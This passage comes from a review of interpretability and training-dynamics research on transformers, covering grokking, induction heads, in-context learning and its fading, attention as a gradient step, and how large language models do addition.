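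These results make a single cause of grokking unlikely. The delay depends on the amount of data, the size of the weights, the encoding of the inputs and the precision of the arithmetic. Most of this work explains when a network will generalize, but not what it will compute when it does.

### Does grokking happen in language models?

A language model usually trains on each text about once, so it has no clear moment when it has fitted its training set but not yet generalized. Researchers who look for grokking in pretraining therefore have to redefine it.

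Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that routes each input through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss had become low and stable, and paired groups of such texts with similar benchmark questions. Performance on the questions rose some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off. This delay was longer for texts that the model learned later, and different groups improved at different times, so the whole model never grokked at once. While the loss stayed flat, similar texts came to take more similar routes through the experts. This similarity tracked benchmark scores much better than the training loss did.

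These findings are suggestive, but a low loss is weak evidence of memorization. Li and colleagues note that the loss can be low on texts the model hasn't yet reached in training, which earlier studies might have counted as generalization. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern.

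Muckatira and colleagues trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, and tested them on pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. They sorted the pairs by whether the phrase containing the contrast occurred word for word in the training text. On five grammatical rules, models reached 80% accuracy on pairs whose phrase occurred in the training text before they reached it on the other pairs. Splitting the pairs at random rarely produced delays as long. Muckatira and colleagues left a sixth rule, which showed no delay, out of the main analysis.

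This is a cleaner comparison, but the delays fell within the first 2,000 updates, so they were far shorter than the gap Power and colleagues saw. Phrases that occur in the training text may also contain more common words, which would make them easier anyway, and random splits don't control for that. Neither study identifies a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit that replaces it. They therefore show delayed generalization in language models, but not that it has the same cause as in modular addition.

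### The bump in the loss curve

Induction heads also appear abruptly, but here the change is visible in the training loss. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer whose results they show, in-context learning developed in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before this window, the loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4, so the models typically gave the 500th token about one and a half times the probability they gave the 50th. The difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was similar in models of very different sizes.

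The heads' prefix-matching scores rose in the same window. The loss also fell faster, which left a visible bump in the curve. The loss averages over so many kinds of prediction that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely affect it, so a visible bump implies a widespread change. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and small models trained on other data showed the same pattern.

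Olsson and colleagues also compared the models' predictions before and after the window, using the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book. The models got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage. They got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. We would expect both changes from heads that repeat whatever followed the same token last time.

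The checkpoints show when changes happened and in what order, which a finished model can't, but they leave the cause uncertain. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so two changes that look simultaneous could have happened some way apart. Even a perfect record would not rule out a common cause, such as learning to combine layers. A constant score after the window also doesn't prove that the mechanism stayed the same, because as models get better at predicting the 50th token, keeping the same lead at the 500th may take additional mechanisms.

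### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues intervened during training to study causes. Their two-layer network sees two labelled images and has to label a third that matches one of them. The labels are random in each example, so the network cannot memorize them. It first learned to guess between the two labels shown, which gives 50% accuracy, and stayed at that level for a long time. Then the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

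They suspected that the drop came from several parts that are useful only in combination. A toy version shows how this works. Suppose a network has to make the product of three numbers, a × b × c, equal to 1, and its loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

bc(1 − abc)

If all three start at 0.01, this rate is only about 0.0001. As they grow, they speed each other up. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 takes about 50 units of time, reaching 0.1 takes another 40, and reaching 0.5 takes only about 8 more. On a graph, this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in the loss. But if b and c are held at 1 from the start, the rate for a is 1 − a, and the loss falls smoothly with no plateau.

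Singh and colleagues did the same with a real induction circuit, using a network with one active second-layer head. They clamped parts of the computation, which means that they supplied the correct intermediate results from the first update onwards and left training to learn the rest:

| What the researchers supplied | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
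| First-layer attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The complete output of the previous-token head | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and copying | Almost smooth |
| The previous-token head and matching | Smooth |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact: the previous-token head, one that matches the current item against earlier ones, and one that copies the answer. Researchers had mostly studied matching and assumed that copying was easy.

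Training on more kinds of images slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the sudden drop in the full network's loss, but the difference in cause could not be seen from the loss curve alone. Because each part learns much faster by itself, Singh and colleagues suggest that short runs with clamping might predict how a long run will respond to new data. This would require knowing the mechanism, since nobody can supply the correct intermediate results of an unknown circuit.

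### A circuit found by following heads through training

Tracking a network over time can also reveal mechanisms that nobody was measuring. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked all 16 heads of a two-layer attention-only language model. They estimated how much information it takes to specify each head's weights. Roughly, they randomly vary one head's weights around their current values, hold all other weights fixed, and measure the average rise in loss. A head counts as simple if many of these variations don't raise the loss.

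The curves for the heads started out similar and then separated. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape alone, the groups matched the types, such as induction heads and previous-token heads, that they had assigned by looking at what each head does. In the second layer, the induction heads measured as simple, and heads that had memorized many common word sequences measured as complex.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the measurement on text predictions from a one-layer model, which contain only the simpler sequences. Midway through training, the first-layer memorizing heads started to lose information about these sequences. This was unexpected, because removing those heads at the end of training still made the model worse at predicting word sequences. One of them had changed function between updates 8,500 and 50,000. It first handled one set of word sequences, but later removing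 it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets and quotation marks, as did removing a particular second-layer head.

The two layers had apparently begun to work together. To test this, the researchers replaced what the first-layer heads passed to the second-layer bracket head with average values. The model got worse at closing a quotation inside brackets, and this effect appeared at about the time the first-layer head seemed to change roles. For brackets with nothing nested inside, the same replacement had little effect by the end of training. Wang and colleagues call the combination a multigram circuit, which nobody had identified before.

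Examining the final weights might have revealed the connection between the layers, but it would not have shown that the first-layer heads had once done something else. The measure is rougher than the tests that confirmed the circuit. Its mathematical justification assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through. Wang and colleagues trust it more for ranking heads than for giving exact values.

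Two-layer models behave like one-layer models for the first part of training, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that any cooperation between layers on longer sequences would probably begin when the two kinds of model diverge, and that it might displace simpler knowledge. They based this expectation on earlier checkpoints of similar models, but they did not specify which heads would cooperate or that those heads would handle nested brackets.

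## Changing the training data: what produces in-context learning, and what it computes

In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, to predict the next token of text. It could also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, although its training objective did not explicitly include learning from examples. Checkpoints show when this ability develops. To find out which conditions produce it, researchers have trained small networks on artificial data and changed one property of the data at a time.

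### What GPT-3's makers expected

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets without changing its weights. They put solved examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new problem. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more. It could also unscramble words and use an invented word after reading its definition, but it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another.

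In-context learning did not surprise the GPT-3 team. They credit one of their members, Alec Radford, with first showing that language models can learn from examples in the prompt, though earlier results had been weak. They knew the loss falls smoothly as models grow, thought in-context learning could plausibly improve too, and trained GPT-3 to test this. Across eight models, the smallest with 125 million weights, larger models often benefited more from examples.

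This forecast predicted performance correctly but did not explain the mechanism. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognized tasks it had seen in training. They suspected the answer varied by task, and called understanding how few-shot learning works "an important unexplored direction".

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea of recognition. A document usually stays coherent over a long stretch, so a model that infers the kind of document will predict the rest better. The examples in a prompt also have something in common, which the model can infer in the same way. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with this kind of coherence, and both transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, learned in context after training on it.

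### Bursty and skewed data

Earlier researchers had trained networks to do few-shot learning by reshuffling the labels in every training sequence, so that a network had to get them from the context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) kept the labels fixed to see when the ability would arise without training that required it.

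Each of their training sequences contained eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image for the transformer to label. The transformer could do this by storing every character's label in its weights, which they call in-weights learning. In some sequences, which they call bursty, it could also find the label earlier in the sequence, because the ninth image's class appeared three times among the first eight images. One other class also appeared three times, so copying the most common label would not work.

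The researchers used two tests to tell the methods apart. To test in-context learning, they showed the model four images each of two characters that had never appeared in training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. They then asked for the label of a ninth image, which showed one of the two characters, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. To test in-weights learning, they used characters from training with their usual labels, but left the ninth image's class out of the context.

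A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, as did raising it to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. In-context learning also improved when a class could have several labels, as long as its label stayed the same within a sequence. The researchers were more surprised that it improved when the images within a class varied more. Variation makes the problem harder, but it hampered memorization more than it hampered looking back at earlier examples in the sequence.

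In most of these experiments a network did one kind of learning or the other, whereas large language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both in one network by making some classes much more common than others. They used Zipf's law, under which the class of rank r appears with a probability proportional to

1 / r^α

With α = 0, all classes are equally common, and the network learned only from context. With α = 1 and 12,800 classes, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of the data. The network stored the labels of those ten in its weights and still learned new characters from context. With α = 3, three classes make up 97% of the data, and in-context learning disappeared. Word frequencies in natural languages follow Zipf's law with α close to 1. Words are also bursty, so a rare name that appears once in a text is likely to appear again. Both properties are therefore plausible causes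 of in-context learning in language models, but the evidence comes from small networks labelling pictures.

The data alone were not enough to produce in-context learning. Recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, never rose above chance on the in-context test, even after a broad search over hyperparameters. This seems to conflict with the results of Xie and colleagues, whose LSTMs did learn in context. The difference may come from the tests, since their LSTMs had to infer which familiar kind of document a prompt belonged to, while these networks had to match characters they had never seen.

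### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 updates. Singh, Chan and colleagues continued for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). Every training sequence was bursty, so the network could always get the right label from the context. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared as the network gradually came to rely on labels stored in its weights instead. The training loss kept falling during this change, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed it.

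Adding layers did not prevent the decline of in-context learning. More classes slowed it, and a Zipf distribution with α = 1 delayed it. A penalty on large weights prevented it throughout training, although too strong a penalty brought it back. The researchers infer that looking back at the context takes smaller weights than storing the labels. Without the penalty, memorized answers replace the more general method, the reverse of what happens in grokking.

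Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning fades, even though it works, because it competes with in-weights learning for room in the residual stream. In-context learning lasted longer in networks with a wider stream, but the extra width might simply have made that method easier to learn. They therefore trained other networks on data that allowed only one of the two methods. Extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning, which supports the competition explanation.

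They also proposed a reason why the network ends up relying on memorized labels. Softmax never puts all the attention on the matching images, so a network that takes labels from its context always mixes in a little of the wrong ones. Memorized labels can lower the loss slightly further.

A later dissertation, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (Singh, 2025), reports that the winning strategy relies largely on the weights but shares two of the three subcircuits identified in the clamping experiments. It therefore helps in-context learning form before replacing it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning persisted when the final image was an exact copy of one in the context. This fits the explanation based on imperfect matching, because identical images are easier to match.

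Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with token embeddings from Meta's LLaMA models, and in-context learning still faded. They did not train large language models, but they suggest that the many rare words in ordinary text may delay the fading in such models, which would explain why nobody had reported it there.

### How many tasks are enough?

An ideal learner's predictions can be calculated exactly for linear regression, but are hard to determine for pictures. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) defined a task as a list w of eight numbers. Each example pairs a random input x, also eight numbers, with the answer y = w·x plus some noise. A prompt contains up to 16 examples of one task, and the transformer predicts each answer from the examples before it. The training data contain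 M different tasks, each repeated many times with new inputs.

Two methods are ideal in different senses:

- The memorizing method keeps a list of the M training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far. No other method has a lower expected training loss.
- Ridge regression treats every possible w as a candidate and estimates it as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y hold the examples, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. It is the best method for new tasks.

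A version in which each task is a single number w shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = 4, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, which come from the new task w = 2. The squared errors add up to 5 for w = 1 and 20 for w = 4. The memorizing method weights the two tasks in the ratio e^(−10) to e^(−40), so it estimates w as 1.00. Ridge regression estimates it as (1×2 + 2×4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25), or 1.90.

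With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave it more training data without adding tasks. The extra data brought it closer to memorizing if the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression if it was above.

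The second result is striking because memorizing would still have given a lower training loss. Someone reasoning from the objective alone would have predicted memorizing for any number of tasks. The rest of the setup also affected what the network learned. The threshold fell with stronger weight decay, was only about 2,000 to 4,000 tasks in a smaller transformer, and roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of dimensions.

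*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that some researchers use "diversity" to mean the number of tasks of one kind, as Raventós and colleagues do, while others mean the number of different kinds, such as linear and quadratic regression. It also describes mixed evidence on whether in-context learning extends to data unlike the training data. A threshold from one experiment therefore can't be applied to language, where it isn't even clear how to count tasks.

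### From single symbols to pairs

Unlike regression prompts, ordinary text does not separate inputs from answers. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Each training sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so a network had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

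Their two-layer attention-only transformers went through three stages. Take the sequence A B A B A B A, with A and B as the only symbols:

| Stage | Method | Prediction for the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat all symbols as equally likely | A 50%, B 50% |
| 2 | Count single symbols (4 A's, 3 B's) | A 56%, B 44% |
| 3 | Count what followed earlier A's (B three times) | A 20%, B 80% |

The percentages in the last two rows come from adding 1 to each count, which keeps a short sequence from giving probabilities of 0% or 100%. For the third stage, this is the standard Bayesian estimate when all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. The loss stayed almost level during the second stage and then dropped quickly. By the end, the network had a version of the induction circuit that attends to every symbol that followed an earlier copy of the current one. One-layer transformers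 never reached the third stage.

Learning to count single symbols apparently delays transformers in learning the better method, counting pairs, rather than helping them reach it. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains in which single-symbol counts carry no information. These networks learned to count pairs much faster, even when the researchers tested them on the original kind of chain.

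Their analysis of a simplified model also implied that, on the way to the solution, the first layer should start looking at the symbols one, three, five and so on places back. The reason is intuitive with two symbols. If a chain tends to alternate, a symbol usually differs from those one and three places back, and if it tends to repeat, it usually matches both. The symbol two places back usually matches in either case, so it doesn't help tell the two kinds of chain apart. The researchers found the same pattern in real transformers shortly before the loss dropped. This comes close to an advance prediction of an internal detail, although they had designed the simplified model around a circuit they already knew.

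How much of this applies to language is uncertain. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note that the statistics of a language model's training data are unlikely to change completely with every batch. They also study natural text, where the formation of induction heads depends on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat.

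### Loss against complexity

The threshold and the fading look like separate discoveries. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both as a trade-off between how well a method fits the training data and how complicated it is. They compare a memorizing method, which knows only the training tasks, with a generalizing method, which allows for every task that could have occurred. After N updates, the odds between the two are

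log (odds of memorizing) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the average training loss is for memorizing than for the other method, and ΔK is how much more complex memorizing is. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues used ordinary compression programs to compress the code and data each method needs, then raised the compressed sizes to a power β. The network's prediction is an average of the two methods' predictions, weighted by these odds.

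At first N is small, so ΔK dominates and the simpler, generalizing method wins. The first term grows with training until memorizing takes over, which is the fading. The switch comes when the two terms are equal:

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

More training tasks make the memorizing method more complicated and reduce its advantage in loss, and both changes delay the switch. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK would make the wait four times as long. With enough tasks, training ends before the switch happens, which looks like a threshold in the number of tasks.

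Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ to the outputs of trained transformers, for each of three kinds of task. The formula then matched the networks closely, including under conditions they had left out of the fit. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation in predictions on average. It also predicted that the time before the switch would grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. Experimental results matched this prediction except for the two longest times.

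The account conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that above the threshold a transformer only gets closer to the generalizing method. In a task about drawing coloured balls from urns, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) tentatively supports a limit on the number of tasks, above which a network would never switch to memorizing. In its experiments with mixtures of Markov chains, networks trained on more than about 250 chains memorized only some of them. The researchers hypothesize that the limit is roughly 7,000 chains, and a second extrapolation puts it near 5,000. Finite training runs can't easily show whether a network would never switch or would switch only after much longer training.

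The formula also needs three numbers from networks that have already finished training. Theorists have since tried to do without them. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives learning curves for a simplified model, in which the loss on test data rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) treats documents that each have one of D topics, with K words in the vocabulary. In-context learning comes first, lasts longer when there are more topics, and then gives way to knowledge of the particular topics. With N documents of T words each, the losses of transformers under many different conditions fall on the same curve when plotted against

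NT / DK

The corpus contains NT words, and a network that memorizes the topics has to learn roughly DK word probabilities, so this ratio is the number of training words per probability.

In all these accounts, researchers specify the candidate methods, or a simplified model that can express them, and work out which one prevails. Wurgaft and colleagues did not look at the weights. Together with the data experiments, their work shows that burstiness, rare classes, the number of tasks and the length of training affect whether a network learns from context. It does not show which steps the network goes through to do so.

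### A gradient step inside one layer

One proposal is that a transformer learns from its prompt by performing gradient descent in its activations while its weights stay fixed. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows how a single attention layer can implement gradient descent for linear regression.

Suppose the prompt contains examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and we want a list of numbers w such that w·x is close to y. The least-squares loss is

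L(w) = ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

and its gradient is

∇L(w) = Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i

If w starts at zero, the gradient is −Σ y_i x_i. One step with learning rate η therefore gives

w = η Σ y_i x_i

For a new input q, which is called the query, the prediction is

w·q = η Σ y_i (x_i·q)

This prediction is a sum of the past answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. Attention computes the same kind of sum. In "linear attention", which leaves out the softmax, a head weights each value by the dot product of its key with the query. The head makes exactly the prediction above if its keys are the x_i, its query is q and its values are the y_i multiplied by η.

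Suppose the examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, the query is (1, 1) and η = 1. Gradient descent moves w from (0, 0) to 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3), so the prediction is (2, 3)·(1, 1) = 5. The attention layer gets the same answer without computing w. It computes the matches (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1 and (0, 1)·(1, 1) = 1, multiplies each by its example's label, and adds the results to get 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5.

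A single step of gradient descent is a crude way to learn. If the first example appears twice in the prompt, w becomes (4, 3) and the prediction rises to 7, although the repetition adds no information. More layers can correct the error by taking further steps. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* also reports that trained networks improve on plain gradient descent by adjusting for the distribution of the inputs. Such an adjustment would cancel the double counting here.

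### Is a possible construction an actual mechanism?

The derivation shows that a layer could do this, but it is no evidence that training leads a network to do it, let alone that a language model does it when translating a sentence. Raventós and colleagues made the first point in 2023, writing that researchers needed more experiments to test whether trained transformers match the proposed constructions.

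For small linear models, this objection has a good answer. Different weight matrices can have the same effect, because the layer's output depends only on certain products of matrices. After this was taken into account, the trained networks' weights matched the 2022 construction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain why. Under its assumptions about the regression data, a single layer of linear attention cannot do better than one gradient step, so training that minimizes the loss should produce a layer that performs this step. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) cites an analysis of training itself, in which a simplified transformer develops the ability to learn linear functions from its prompt.

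The reply weakens as the models become more realistic. Ordinary attention weights are never negative, but the match x_i·q can be. Language models also have MLP layers and many attention layers, and their prompts aren't neat pairs of numbers. The argument started from the resemblance between linear attention and a gradient step, which doesn't show what a trained language model does. Some researchers have nonetheless relied on that resemblance to describe in-context learning in language models as a kind of implicit fine-tuning. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* questions whether plain self-attention is suitable for general tasks.

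Matching outputs would not identify the procedure a transformer uses either. In the example with two different inputs, one gradient step and solving the equations exactly both give 5. On longer prompts, many small gradient steps converge to the exact least-squares answer. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression could be using any of several procedures.

In some cases, though, one step of gradient descent and counting pairs may be the same computation. Suppose each x_i is a one-hot vector for a symbol and each y_i is a one-hot vector for the symbol that came next. The match x_i·q is then 1 if the two symbols are the same and 0 if they differ, so the gradient step adds up the vectors for the symbols that followed earlier copies of the current one. Apart from scaling, the sum gives the pair counts of Edelman and colleagues.

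### Which heads matter in language models?

In large language models, researchers have looked for the attention heads on which in-context learning depends. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt dispute this for few-shot tasks, which they found depend more on function-vector heads, which represent the demonstrated task, than on induction heads.

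Researchers find such heads with a swap test. For example, they run the model on many prompts that list antonym pairs, such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", and average a head's output. They then paste that average into a run on a prompt whose answers they have shuffled, so that its examples no longer pair antonyms. If the model becomes more likely to answer "big" with "small", the head's output carried information about the task. An induction head would copy a word from the prompt, but here "small" need not appear in the prompt.

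Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with heads that represent tasks in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, including GPT-2 and the Pythia series. They describe the two kinds as distinct but correlated. The correlation matters for ablations because, if some heads do both jobs, removing the strongest induction heads may also impair the model's ability to represent tasks. Researchers would then wrongly attribute the resulting damage to the loss of induction.

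The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text. Some of that improvement comes from repeated names and phrases, which induction heads are well suited to predicting. Few-shot tests instead count correct answers to new problems, where copying often doesn't help. Induction heads could therefore matter much more by the first measure than by the second. Aoyama and colleagues likewise describe function-vector heads as performing few-shot in-context learning.

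A function vector resembles the list w in the regression problems, since both summarize what the examples have in common. The swap test identifies heads that pass on this summary, but it doesn't show how the model computed it from the examples. The model could have retrieved a task learned in training, as Xie and colleagues proposed, or built up the summary step by step, as gradient descent would. Brown and colleagues left the same question open in 2020.

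## Looking inside large language models: arithmetic and an unplanned workspace

Researchers know in detail how some small transformers add, so arithmetic is a natural test of whether large language models use the same methods. The small transformers trained only on sums, whereas a large language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict all kinds of text.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

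Each of these numbers is a single token, so nothing in the input shows that 37 consists of a 3 and a 7. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. It contained strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The numbers below 100 also lay roughly along a straight line. A point that circles while it moves along a line traces a helix, and they propose a generalized helix in which several circles share one line. It describes a number a by nine values. One is a itself, and the other eight are the pairs

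cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included the period of 100 partly because our number system is base ten.

A model could then add two numbers by adding their angles, as the modular addition network does. For 37 + 48, this works as follows:

| Period | Angle of 37 (in turns) | Angle of 48 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | The answer is odd |
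| 5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 7/10 | 8/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 37/100 | 48/100 | 85/100 | It ends in 85 |

The last circle gives both digits by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so the shorter periods help to separate them. All four periods divide 100, so 85 and 185 fall at the same point on every circle, and only the line distinguishes them.

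To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded the residual stream at the first number of one sum. They then ran the model on a sum with a different first number, pasted in an approximation of the recorded state, and measured how far the logit of the original answer rose. These are the largest rises at any layer:

| What they pasted in | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| The full recorded state | 8.34 |
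| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| A general statistical summary with nine dimensions | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the general summary did better than the helix, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through the layers:

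1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

They conclude that all three models use Clock, the angle-adding method found in small networks. The evidence is strongest for GPT-J. For the other two, they rely mainly on finding a helix for a + b at the last token. The helix shows the form of the answer but not how the model computed it, since the rival Pizza method also ends in waves in a + b. In small networks, Zhong and colleagues had to measure how the logits depended on a − b to tell the two methods apart.

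The periods are less arbitrary than the frequencies in modular addition, which varied from seed to seed. Some periods fit text better than others because people write numbers in base ten and often care whether a number is even. Someone who expected to find circles in a language model could have guessed several of the periods from the data.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They argue that the models combine many simple rules rather than memorizing answers or running a general algorithm.

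The researchers tested all four basic operations with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components affect the answer, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information to the last position, where the MLP layers produce the answer. This circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer, when the researchers set everything outside it to its average activity. In the middle and late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to compute the answer.

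One of these neurons is active on subtraction problems whose answers lie between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those answers. Others respond to a feature of a single number, such as whether it falls within a certain range. Several rules together can narrow the answer to 158, though none does so alone. For example, "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" leave 158, 168 and 178, and "between 140 and 160" then leaves only 158. In the model, each rule that fits an answer adds a little to that answer's logit.

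Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking at patterns of activity. A program then matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type. A neuron qualified if more than 60% of the relevant prompts overlapped, which is a fairly loose criterion. The 91% is therefore the share of neurons with a recognizable tendency, and doesn't measure how much of their behaviour the rules explain.

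Nikankin and colleagues also looked at checkpoints from training and found that the rules developed gradually and accounted for most of the model's arithmetic even at early stages. They saw no sign of the sequence found in grokking, where a compact algorithm replaces memorized answers.

### How far the accounts agree

The two accounts are partly compatible because the helix is a pattern in the residual stream, while the rules describe single neurons. A neuron that responds to one part of the period-10 circle for a + b would appear to follow a rule about the last digit, and one that responds to a stretch of the period-100 circle would appear to follow a rule about a range. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter, but consider them only part of a more complicated mechanism.

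The remaining disagreement is about how the neurons work together. If they implement Clock, their errors should cancel in an organized way, as Yip and colleagues found in small networks, but a loose collection of rules does not need this organization. The models' wrong answers could also help settle the question. GPT-J gets about a fifth of the sums wrong, so it is not cleanly carrying out an exact procedure. If the cause is a blurred helix, the answers should often be off by exactly 10, because numbers that differ by 10 have the same position on three of the four circles. Gaps in a set of rules would not necessarily produce that pattern.

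*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. The first path resembles a range rule and the second a last-digit rule, though both would also fit a helix with long and short periods.

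When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Many texts explain addition this way, so a model that predicts text can learn the explanation separately from the mechanism it uses to add. Claude's account is therefore poor evidence about that mechanism.

### A lens for unwritten words

Many questions take several steps to answer, with intermediate results that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a common format in which Anthropic's Claude models keep such results. They took the idea from global workspace theory, in which many specialized processors in the brain work in parallel without our awareness. According to the theory, we become aware of information when it enters a small shared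 workspace that all the processors can read.

People can usually put the contents of this workspace into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore searched for patterns of activity that a model could put into words, then tested whether those patterns had the workspace's other properties. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in three steps:

1. At a given layer, calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream would change the stream at the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The matrix that holds these rates of change is called the Jacobian.
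2. Average the Jacobians over many positions and 1,000 prompts.
3. Multiply by the model's final matrix. This gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary.

Averaging separates a general tendency from what happens in one context. Suppose that pushing the stream in some direction changes the logit of "spider" by 3, 2 and 4 in three contexts, and the logit of "the" by 6, −5 and −1. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens links this direction to "spider" and not to "the". If the stream points strongly in this direction, the model is more likely to write "spider" at some point, though it may never do so.

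An older method, the logit lens, applies the final matrix directly to earlier layers. It gives similar results near the end of the network but often fails earlier, because the format of the stream changes from layer to layer.

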